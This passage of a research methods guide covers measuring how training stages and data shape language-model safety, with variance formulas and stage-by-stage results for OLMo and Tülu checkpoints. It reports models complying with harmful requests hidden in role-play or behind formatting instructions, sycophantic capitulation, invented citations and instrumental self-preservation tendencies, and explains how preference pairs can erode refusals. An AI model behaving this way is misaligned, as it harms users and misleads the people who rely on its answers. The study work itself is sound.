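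Chang and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and several were wrong. They expected the data recipe to affect which prompts a model fails on at least as much as the pretraining run does, but the pretraining run had the larger effect. They also expected models to fail more often with the replacement safety data, but it halved the failure rate on the main recipe. Without written predictions, they could have presented either result as expected. They also list eleven departures from their plan. In the most serious, a miss on one source in the second reproduction check should have stopped the project until they found the cause, but they kept training while they investigated. Because the rule was written down, readers can see that it was broken and judge whether the later diagnosis justified continuing.

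### A worked plan on OLMo 2 1B

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much the safety examples in SFT contribute to refusals in OLMo 2 1B. A two-arm experiment would replace those examples with neutral ones in one arm and leave DPO unchanged, but DPO may supply some of the safety training removed from SFT. None of the sources of Ai2's 378,301 preference pairs is labeled as safety data, but Chang and colleagues found that 4.35% of the pairs, about 16,500, have prompts that match or substantially overlap Tülu 3's safety examples.

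A 2×2 design deals with this by training models with every combination of two changes. One change replaces the safety data in SFT with neutral data. The other cleans the DPO data by replacing pairs that have safety prompts with an equal number of neutral pairs. This gives four arms, or cells. The refusal rates below are invented to show the calculation.

| | DPO pairs as released | DPO pairs cleaned |
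|---|---|---|
| SFT safety data kept | 60% | 58% |
| SFT safety data replaced | 30% | 20% |

The main effect of a change is the average of its effects with and without the other change. Replacing the SFT data lowers refusal by 30 points with the released pairs and by 38 with the cleaned pairs, so its main effect is −34 points. Cleaning the pairs lowers refusal by 2 points when the SFT safety data are present and by 10 when they are absent, so its main effect is −6 points.

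The interaction measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Here it is −38 − (−30), or −8 points. Making both changes produces a drop of 40 points, 8 more than the sum of the drops from each change alone. In these invented results, the DPO pairs partly make up for missing SFT data. A laboratory that had run only the left-hand column would have reported an effect of −30 and missed part of what the SFT examples do. Some papers define the interaction as half this quantity, so a report should state its formula.

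Under this plan, the laboratory would start every SFT run from the "stage2-ingredient3" checkpoint and use the mixture Ai2 made for this model. Walsh and colleagues describe two slightly different mixtures, one for the 7B and 13B models and another for the 1B and 32B, so the laboratory should specify in the plan which one it uses. Training would stop after DPO. The laboratory would test each model on harmful prompts, harmless prompts and a few capability benchmarks, after SFT and again after DPO.

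Each SFT model can be the starting point for two DPO runs, one on the released pairs and one on the cleaned pairs. For models of the same size, Chang and colleagues used about 30 H200-hours per model on SFT and DPO, including 17 for SFT. At that rate, four models in each cell would need about 480 hours with separate SFT runs and 340 with shared ones. Sharing also gives a more precise estimate of the effect of cleaning the pairs, because both DPO runs start with the same random variation from SFT. However, it gives less information about the effect of the SFT change, because two DPO runs from one SFT model are not independent tests of the SFT data.

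Even with the safety prompts removed, models in the bottom row of the table still learn from text written by a safety-trained model, because Ai2 built the preference pairs with responses from its own SFT model, which had learned from the safety data. Generating new pairs from each arm's own SFT model would prevent this, but the arms' DPO data would then differ for reasons besides the cleaning.

### How much models from one recipe differ

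The number of runs needed depends on how much refusal rates vary between runs of the same recipe. The best evidence on this for safety training comes from Chang and colleagues, who post-trained 150 models, six for each DataDecide recipe (three pretraining runs, with two post-training runs on each). Every model answered each jailbreak prompt 20 times, and a prompt's failure rate is the share of those answers that did not refuse. The researchers corrected their correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers.

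The prompts a model failed on depended mostly on its pretraining run. The correlation across prompts fell from 0.984 to 0.811 with a new pretraining run, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the recipe was new too. These three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

For the overall failure rate, by contrast, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, and differences between training runs accounted for the rest (32% from pretraining and 19% from post-training). When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Even when the recipes' averages were at least 2 points apart, 14.8% of single-model comparisons gave the opposite order.

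These percentages are rough and depend on the score. The 95% interval for the recipe's share is 12% to 70%. With a different automated judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. On harmless prompts, the pretraining run accounted for 72%, so measuring over-refusal on only one base model is particularly unreliable. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable set at the sizes of commercial assistants.

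Fixing the seed does not remove this variation. The two reruns of one DataDecide model used the same seed, code and data as the original. After identical post-training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.81 for different seeds than to the 0.98 for a shared base model. The runs diverge because processors add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a short test, two such runs differed in most of their weights after one step. By the end of a full run, a rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with another seed. Of two further runs, one shared only its initial weights with a released model and the other shared only its data order. Neither made the failures detectably more alike.

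Using the same seed for both arms of a pretraining experiment therefore does not usefully pair them. Random variation from pretraining cancels only if both arms start from the same trained weights. A second run with an old seed is nearly as informative as a run with a new one, so researchers should count runs rather than seeds.

In tests of ordinary capabilities, too, averages can be stable while individual answers vary. van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on most tasks was largely stable from run to run, apart from the two outliers. They also measured how closely runs agreed on individual multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two of the benchmarks, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two Pythia models can therefore have the same accuracy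 but get different questions right. These models had no safety training and at most 410 million parameters, so their stable averages are not a reason to expect stable refusal rates.

Post-training results also vary, even from a fixed base model. When Chang and colleagues changed only the DPO seed on one OLMo 2 1B model, refusal rates changed by 2.8 to 7.6 points depending on the prompt source, with the largest change on a test of over-refusal. DPO could also magnify small differences between SFT models. Their SFT model and Ai2's had refusal rates within 0.8 points of each other on every source, but after DPO with the same seed, the rates differed by 4.2 points on one source.

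Large effects can be detected despite this much noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of four models five times with different seeds. The harmfulness scores varied, sometimes substantially, but were always well above the original model's. Effects of only a few points are much harder to establish.

### The standard error of the effect

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated effect and the true one. To calculate it, let B be the standard deviation of the safety score across pretraining runs of one recipe, and P its standard deviation across post-training runs on one base model. Suppose each arm has b base models, with p post-training runs on each.

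The accidents of pretraining average out over b base models, and those of post-training over all b × p finished models. As Chang and colleagues also give it, the variance of one arm's mean, the square of its standard error, is

B²/b + P²/(b × p)

In a pretraining experiment, such as a test of a filter on web text, the arms necessarily have different base models. Their errors are independent, so the variances add:

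standard error = √[2 × (B²/b + P²/(b × p))]

In a post-training experiment, both arms can use the same base models. A base model that happens to refuse 4 points more than average raises both arms by 4 points, and this cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Only the post-training term is left:

standard error = √[2 × P²/(b × p)]

If, for example, B is 4 points and P is 3.1 points, a pretraining comparison with three base models per arm and two post-training runs on each has a standard error of √[2 × (16/3 + 9.61/6)], or 3.7 points. A post-training comparison with the same number of finished models has a standard error of √[2 × 9.61/6], or 1.8 points. With only one run per arm, the pretraining comparison's standard error is 7.2 points.

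Chang and colleagues measured somewhat smaller values on jailbreak prompts, 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training runs. On harmless prompts they measured 4.1 and 1.9. The illustrative values are therefore somewhat cautious for most purposes, though results from a single source of prompts can vary more than an average over several sources.

The table applies the formulas to several designs. It lists the number of base models in each arm for pretraining comparisons and the number shared by both arms for post-training comparisons. The detectable effect, about 3.24 standard errors, is the size of effect that a test at the 5% level would find 90% of the time.

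| Base models × post-training runs on each | Pretraining comparison: standard error | Detectable effect | Post-training comparison: standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 7.2 | 23 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 1 × 4 | 6.1 | 20 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 3 × 1 | 4.1 | 13 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 × 2 | 3.7 | 12 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 6 × 1 | 2.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 12 × 1 | 2.1 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |

Repeating post-training on one base model does little to make a pretraining comparison more reliable, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from variation between pretraining runs. The general rule is to repeat training from the point where the arms first differ. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which changes the data in mid-training, uses a single trained model for most of its results because retraining costs far more than testing. For one Gemma 3 12B experiment, it repeats the later fine-tuning several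 times from a fixed mid-trained model. This shows how much results vary between fine-tuning runs, but cannot show whether another mid-training run on the same data would have produced a model that behaved differently.

The smaller standard error for post-training comparisons applies only if the change has the same effect on every base model. If the effect varies between base models with a standard deviation of I, the variance increases by I²/b. When I is 3 points, the standard error for the 3 × 2 design rises from 1.8 to 2.5 points. Extra post-training runs on the same base models do not reduce this increase in variance.

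There is some reason to expect such variation. When Chang and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's safety data, the failure rate fell by 24 points on the main pretraining recipe but by only about 16 and 14 points on two others. The noise they measured between post-training runs would not easily explain gaps that large. The figures compare different recipes, not repeated runs of one recipe, so they don't give a value for I, but they are a reason not to test safety data on a single base model. OLMo 2 1B has only one pretraining run, so the 2×2 plan would establish effects for that run alone. A sensible check would be to repeat the plan's two most different cells on three DataDecide base models trained with the same recipe.

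In the 2×2 plan, each main effect is estimated from all four cells. With four independently trained models per cell and P at 3.1 points, the standard error of a main effect is 3.1/√4, or about 1.6 points. The interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice as large, at 3.1 points. An interaction of −8 points would show up fairly clearly, but one of −3 would not. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many runs.

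The prompts also add uncertainty. If a model answers each of 300 prompts once and refuses half of them, its refusal rate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points from the choice of prompts and answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. When prompts come in related groups, such as rewordings of one request, the calculation should treat each group as the unit, since ten rewordings carry less information than ten separate requests.

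More prompts cannot make up for missing training runs. Chang and colleagues used thousands of prompts and 20 answers to each, so random sampling of the answers contributed only 0.15 points to the scores, but the differences between runs stayed at 2 to 3 points. A claim about the training data needs an error bar calculated over training runs, because one calculated over prompts describes how a particular pair of models would compare on other prompts.

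### Choosing the number of runs

A researcher can turn the calculation round and ask how many runs a given effect requires. For a test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success, the number of independent runs per arm is about

21 × (standard deviation / effect)²

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for reasoning rather than safety, calculated how many runs it would need to detect its own effects. Results from three runs that differed only in seed had a range of 7.7 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. Given the standard deviation of about 4.4 points across those runs, detecting the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

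With the illustrative values, a post-training experiment on shared base models needs about two runs per arm to detect a 10-point effect and about eight for a 5-point effect. A pretraining experiment with one post-training run per base model needs about six pretraining runs per arm for a 10-point effect and about 22 for a 5-point effect. These numbers are slightly too low for the smallest experiments because the formula assumes the researcher already knows the standard deviation.

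A small pilot gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The 4.4-point estimate from three runs has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from three runs per arm to several hundred. It is better to plan with the variance from a larger study of similar models and check it against a few repeated runs of the control arm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends doing those repeats before any ablation. If the control models differ from one another by more than the effect the laboratory hopes to find, the laboratory can change the plan before training the other arm.

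Using few runs also widens the final confidence interval. With three base models in each arm of a pretraining comparison, the noise estimate has only four degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information), so the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimated effect, instead of the usual 2. With a standard error of 3.7 points, the interval is roughly ±10 points, so a measured effect of 8 points would still be compatible with no effect.

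When a laboratory pays for the pretraining, the most efficient number of post-training runs per base model is (P/B) × √(cost of a pretraining run / cost of a post-training run). Chang and colleagues used about 745 H200-hours to pretrain a 1B model and about 32 to post-train and test one. With the illustrative values of P and B, the formula then gives between three and four runs. Using two runs instead of four raises the total cost of reaching the same precision by only about 5%.

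When the base models already exist, the laboratory should use all of them before repeating post-training on any. DataDecide provides three 1B models per recipe. If B is 4 points, the pretraining term alone keeps the standard error of the difference between two recipes above √(2 × 16/3), or about 3.3 points, however often the laboratory repeats the post-training. The laboratory could expect to detect a difference of about 11 points between two of the released recipes, and would have to pretrain more models to detect a much smaller one.

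## Reading the checkpoints already released at each training stage

A laboratory that cannot afford any of these training runs can test the checkpoints that developers have already released. It runs the same evaluation on the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of a single model and looks for the stage at which the behaviour changes. This only requires generating and grading the answers. Laboratories that plan to retrain can run this comparison first to decide which stage to change.

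### Loading the right files

The table lists three sets of stage checkpoints by the names their developers gave them on Hugging Face. The first two rows come from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The third comes from Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
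|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |
| OLMo 2 13B | OLMo-2-1124-13B | OLMo-2-1124-13B-SFT | OLMo-2-1124-13B-DPO | OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct |

The Olmo 3 row leaves out a step. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that Ai2 started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. The full path is base, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. An experimenter who tests only the four checkpoints in the table will attribute the effects of both rounds of SFT to Instruct SFT.

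Developers can replace the files in a repository without changing its name, so the experimenter should record the exact revision of each model. Naboulsi pinned each of his twelve models to a commit, the identifier of one saved version of a repository. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) does not record revisions for its tests of Olmo 3, so nobody can be certain of repeating them on the same files.

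### Keeping the test the same

A finished assistant takes its input in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from its own. Base models have usually had little or no training on that pattern. Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and used the chat templates for every later checkpoint. People would normally use each model this way, but the difference between the base and SFT checkpoints then includes the effect of the change in format.

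The alternative is to use one format that every checkpoint can read. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) put plain "User" and "Assistant" labels in front of each turn, for base models and assistants alike. This keeps the format constant but tests the assistants in a format few people use. For some models, including Olmo 3 7B Instruct, results with these labels agreed less well with results from the model's own template. The safest course is to test every checkpoint with plain labels, then retest the post-trained ones with their own templates.

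Sampling settings should also stay fixed. Latif and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B's Instruct SFT checkpoint at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The share of unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% up to a temperature of 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3. A temperature of zero reduces this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token. However, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because that also changes the behaviour being measured.

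Zero temperature doesn't make results exactly repeatable either. Latif and colleagues ran that same checkpoint twice at zero and got unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9%, with only 63% of the responses identical. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a repeat as a null test, comparing two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. A stage-by-stage study can do the same with one of its checkpoints. If two runs of the SFT model differ by a point, a one-point change at DPO isn't evidence that DPO had an effect.

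Base models need a further check, because they often ignore the request. If a base model responds to a question about explosives by listing more questions, a judge that looks only for harmful help may mark the response as safe, even though the model has not refused. It is better to count refusals, harmful answers and failures to answer separately. Huang and Cai also tested each checkpoint on questions with known answers and flagged the checkpoints that did badly, since a test cannot measure sycophancy in a model that cannot follow its format.

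### Intervals over prompts

Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the experimenter can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose there are n prompts and each model answers each prompt once. Let b be the number of prompts that drew an unsafe answer only from the second model, and c the number that drew one only from the first. Then

change = (b − c)/n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

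Prompts on which the two models did equally well or badly add nothing to b or c.

On 436 SORRY-Bench prompts, Latif and colleagues found 16 more unsafe answers from the final Think model than from the final Instruct model. Their p-value of 0.0090 implies that 25 prompts drew an unsafe answer from only the Think model and 9 from only the Instruct model. The difference is therefore 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples would give a standard error of 1.6.

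When each model answers every prompt several times, the experimenter averages each model's scores on each prompt and subtracts one model's average from the other's. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

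Like any error bar over prompts, these intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

### Harmful answers across Olmo 3's stages

Latif and colleagues tested twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints: the base model, three stages each of Instruct and Think, and five RL-Zero models. Each checkpoint gave one answer to each of the 436 SORRY-Bench prompts and 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe. Separately, SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small model trained for the purpose, decided whether each response fulfilled the harmful request.

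| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate | Fulfilled, by SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

Both final models are far safer than the base model, and SFT accounts for most of the improvement. Instruct SFT started from Think SFT, so the Instruct model's SORRY-Bench score had already fallen from 39.0% to 8.9% before Instruct SFT began, and it then fell to 3.0%. Some of the first drop may reflect the switch from plain text to a chat template.

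DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. The evidence from SORRY-Bench alone is weak. The Instruct model's unsafe answers rose from 13 to 23, which is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. The rise is about four standard errors on AILuminate, and also when measured by SORRY-Bench's judge. The judges' counts of harmful answers differ widely, but each judge's count rose after DPO.

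Reinforcement learning had no clear effect on the Instruct model. After this stage, the model gave unsafe answers to six fewer prompts on SORRY-Bench and was unsafe slightly more often on AILuminate, but two runs of the same SFT checkpoint had already differed by four prompts. The Instruct branch was safest right after SFT on both benchmarks, and its final model gave about twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as the SFT checkpoint.

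The rise at DPO could still be due to chance in particular training runs, since Chang and colleagues saw changes of similar size or larger when they varied only the DPO seed. But the Think and Instruct models went through DPO separately and both got worse, which is some evidence against chance.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found a much bigger change with a more targeted test. It searched for behaviours that differed between Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints and found a group of prompts that hide a harmful request in a role-play. When it ran those prompts 50 times on each checkpoint, the SFT model gave harmful responses 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 70.0%. The search had picked these prompts because the two models differed on them, so the 31-point gap is weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

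The values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expresses shift in the same direction. One analysis gave the model 43,960 requests at each stage, each pitting two values from a list of 265 against each other. A language model graded how strongly the response favoured each value, and a statistical model of the kind used to rank chess players converted the grades into a score for every value. Values such as age-appropriateness rose during the two rounds of SFT, then fell during DPO relative to values such as luxury and sexual freedom. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least.

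This corroboration is weaker than it appears, because the highest-graded response for many of the cautious values was a refusal. A model that refuses less will seem to have changed its values even if nothing else about it has changed. The analysts wrote a second set of requests and grading examples that avoided refusals, and the shifts were still related to refusal, though less closely. The ranking of values also changed more during Instruct SFT than during Think SFT, whereas in the harmful-request tests most of the fall in unsafe answers came at Think SFT. The stage that matters most can therefore depend on what the researcher measures.

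### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to preference training, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Huang and Cai looked for it in 741 checkpoints from 30 models and their training histories, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining, which happens much earlier.

Each of their main tests starts with a short account of something the narrator did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The measure, which they call capitulation, is

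capitulation = P(verdict changes after the opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes after the neutral remark)

The neutral remark matters because weak models change their verdicts even without pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Olmo 3 7B's capitulation, averaged over 240 accounts, rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first released checkpoint. Apertus 8B's capitulation stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the base and final models, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some cases and falling in others. For example, Olmo 3's Instruct training lowered it, while its Think training raised it.

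Other tests point to post-training as a source of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B Instruct comes to agree with the user on factual questions. The rate more than doubled at DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five families. Huang and Cai report that base models in that study seldom gave up correct answers when challenged, and that the tendency to do so appeared after post-training.

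These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests challenge different kinds of answers. A model that has just answered a factual question correctly has some basis for keeping its answer, but a base model may have no basis for defending a verdict the researchers wrote, and may continue the conversation in the direction the user set. The stage at which sycophancy appears in Olmo 3 therefore depends on which kind the experimenter tests.

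Huang and Cai's more original finding concerns which questions a model gives way on. They recorded the effect of pressure on each account separately and tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicts the final model's. Some accounts are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so they first predicted the final pattern from the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, then added its pattern under pressure and calculated

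I = 1 − (squared error with the pattern under pressure / squared error without it)

on accounts held out from the fitting. A value of 0 means that the earlier pattern under pressure adds nothing, and 1 that it makes the prediction perfect.

For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the value of I was 0.09 for the base model, 0.53 for the SFT checkpoint and 0.92 for the DPO checkpoint. The patterns of other models trained from the same base predicted little of its pattern. The model already had a strong tendency to give way before post-training, but these results show that post-training determined most of where it does so, which an average score would not have shown.

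An auditor with time to examine only some questions can choose them by testing the checkpoint from the previous training stage. Huang and Cai identified the 20% of accounts on which the final Tülu 3 70B model gave way most. When they selected the same number of accounts using the model's DPO checkpoint, 90% were in that group, compared with 50% when they used another assistant built on the same base model.

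### Invented citations

Naboulsi's study is the most carefully planned of these, and it shows how hard it is to compare base models with assistants. He registered his predictions and analysis in advance, then put 900 questions to the four stages of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. A third of the questions had well-known sources in law, science or medicine, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no correct source. Each question came in four versions: plain, with a request for citations, with permission to express uncertainty, and with a request for a long answer. This produced 43,200 answers. Software extracted the citations and looked them up in databases, and a language model with web access checked most of the citations that the databases could not confirm.

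An answer counted as fabricated if it contained any fabricated citation. The odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times as high after SFT as in the base models, and 17 times as high after both DPO and reinforcement learning. On questions with obscure sources, the estimated probability of a fabricated answer rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final models. Under the originally registered scoring rules, it rose from 4.5% to 49.8%.

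Much of the initial rise in invented citations comes from base models hardly citing anything. OLMo 2 13B gave at least one citation in 5.3% of its answers as a base model, 54.9% after SFT and 76.1% after DPO. The base model therefore could not have invented citations in more than 5.3% of its answers. Naboulsi treats the base models' low rates as partly a failure to follow instructions, not a sign of caution. The same problem affects the rise from SFT to DPO, though less severely, since answers with more citations have more chances to include a false one.

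He tested whether the models had learned to invent sources because training rewards answers that look well supported. If so, he predicted, fabrication should rise fastest on questions with obscure sources, where an honest model could offer the least support. But the odds of fabrication grew only 1.09 times as fast per stage on those questions as on questions with well-known sources, and the 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.21 includes no difference. Adding three more models moved the estimate to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

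A second comparison in the study does identify a cause, because it changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. Asking for citations raised the estimated probability of a fabricated answer from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the effect. Asking for citations reduced fabrication in the three original base models but increased it in a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why, and because Qwen's training data are closed, outsiders can't check whether this "base" model had already learned from assistant-style text.

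Anyone testing released checkpoints can use the same method. Changing one feature of the prompt at every stage shows what triggers a behaviour in each model, but not what in the training made it sensitive to that trigger.

### From when to why

Comparing two checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed but not what caused the change, because each stage alters several things at once. Going from SFT to DPO replaces the examples, switches from imitating one response to comparing two, and trains the model for longer. It can also change the style of the answers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found substantially longer responses after DPO in its tests. Any of these differences might have made Olmo 3 more willing to help with harmful requests. Huang and Cai say their results locate changes without isolating a cause. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that OLMo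 2 7B's recall failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 at SFT, and it also describes its stage comparisons as observational.

Reading the training data may not reveal which examples caused a change in behavior. After *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic at DPO, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) looked for the responsible examples. It had a language model label sycophantic responses, and separately used the model's internal activity to pick out suspect pairs. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen using internal activity reduced sycophancy only slightly more than the baselines did. Most of the pairs set a response from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, against one from a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, and few of them have anything obvious to do with agreeing with users. Making progress on the cause required retraining on different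 subsets and different pairs of models.

Training stages with the same name can also have very different effects on safety. Latif and colleagues tested the five RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, on SORRY-Bench. The unsafe rate was 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following, 20.2% for the one trained on a mixture, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general chat, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Researchers who tested only one of these models could have concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model much safer or much more dangerous, depending on which one they chose.

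For the same reason, the safety gap between the Think and Instruct models doesn't measure how learning to reason affects safety. The Instruct model's extra round of SFT alone could have made it safer.

Checkpoints within a stage show more precisely when a behaviour changes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 for instrumental behaviour, meaning the pursuit of things like resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals. This behaviour became more common early in reinforcement learning, then declined to below its starting level. Testing only the first and last checkpoints would have suggested a steady improvement. A turning point within a stage helps researchers decide where to look for a cause, such as a change in the training data at that point, but doesn't establish what the cause was.

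Stage comparisons are more reliable when they rule out a cause. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether Olmo 3 trusts a source less when its description of its methods makes no sense or its statistics are fabricated. Sensitivity to nonsensical methods was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two versions of reinforcement learning. Sensitivity to fabricated statistics was 0.02 after SFT and never exceeded 0.06. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning can have introduced that weakness, because the SFT model already had it. The comparison did not include the base model, so the weakness could have come from SFT or from anything before it.

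## Changing post-training data and retraining

To find out which training examples caused a behaviour, researchers change some of the examples used in a post-training stage and repeat that stage from the same starting checkpoint.

In an early experiment of this kind, Tülu 3 (2024) removed its three safety datasets from the SFT mixture, retrained the 8B model and tested it straight after SFT. The model's average score on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its average on the other benchmarks fell by about half a point. The paper concluded that the safety data were largely independent of the rest of the mixture.

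The experiment had one run per arm, and deleting data without replacing it also shortened the training. Neither problem could plausibly explain an 18-point drop, but either could explain the half-point change in the other scores. The developers tested the model before DPO, so the result doesn't show how much of the lost safety DPO would have restored.

Unlike those safety datasets, examples that make a model less safe carry no label, so a researcher has to find them first.

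### What a preference pair teaches

Each DPO example has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Training starts from the SFT model, and an unchanging copy of that model serves as a reference. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) turns the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference, and a smaller β allows the model to move further.

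At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising m, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the reference model. Ai2's recipes divide each log probability by the length of the response, which changes the size of the steps but not their direction.

The formula does not depend on whether the request is harmful. If y⁺ gives instructions for a crime and y⁻ declines, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to comply rather than refuse. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of m, so training on the same pair then teaches the model to refuse.

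Preference datasets usually contain both kinds of pair. Suppose that, for one type of harmful request, a fraction q of the pairs prefer compliance and the rest prefer refusal. The average loss on these pairs is lowest when σ(m) = q, with m measured for compliance over refusal. At that point, training has multiplied the odds of complying rather than refusing by

(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

If the pairs split evenly, the odds of compliance stay where they were in the SFT model. If 60% prefer compliance, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 when β is 1 and by a factor of about 58 when β is 0.1. Real training stops well short of this point and includes many unrelated pairs, so these figures only illustrate how a modest majority of bad pairs could undo refusals that the model learned in SFT.

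### Tracing a harmful behaviour to its training pairs

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found such pairs in the data for OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused a set of harmful requests almost every time. After DPO, it still refused them when they stood alone, but complied about 7% of the time when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In the 32B model, the rate was about 25%. Standard safety tests would miss this because they rarely add such instructions.

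The 7B model's preference data contain 378,341 pairs, which Ai2 produced automatically from the responses of 20 language models, with GPT-4o as the grader. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all of them by how closely each one matched the change in behaviour:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 on which only the DPO model, and only with a formatting instruction, gave a harmful answer.
2. They gave the SFT model each of these prompts followed by a harmful answer, and then by a harmless one. Each time they recorded its activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads, at layer 20 and averaged them over the answer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a difference for each prompt, and the mean of the 150 differences is the behaviour vector, v.
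3. For every training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred response, which gave a second vector, d.
4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, (v · d) / (|v| |d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

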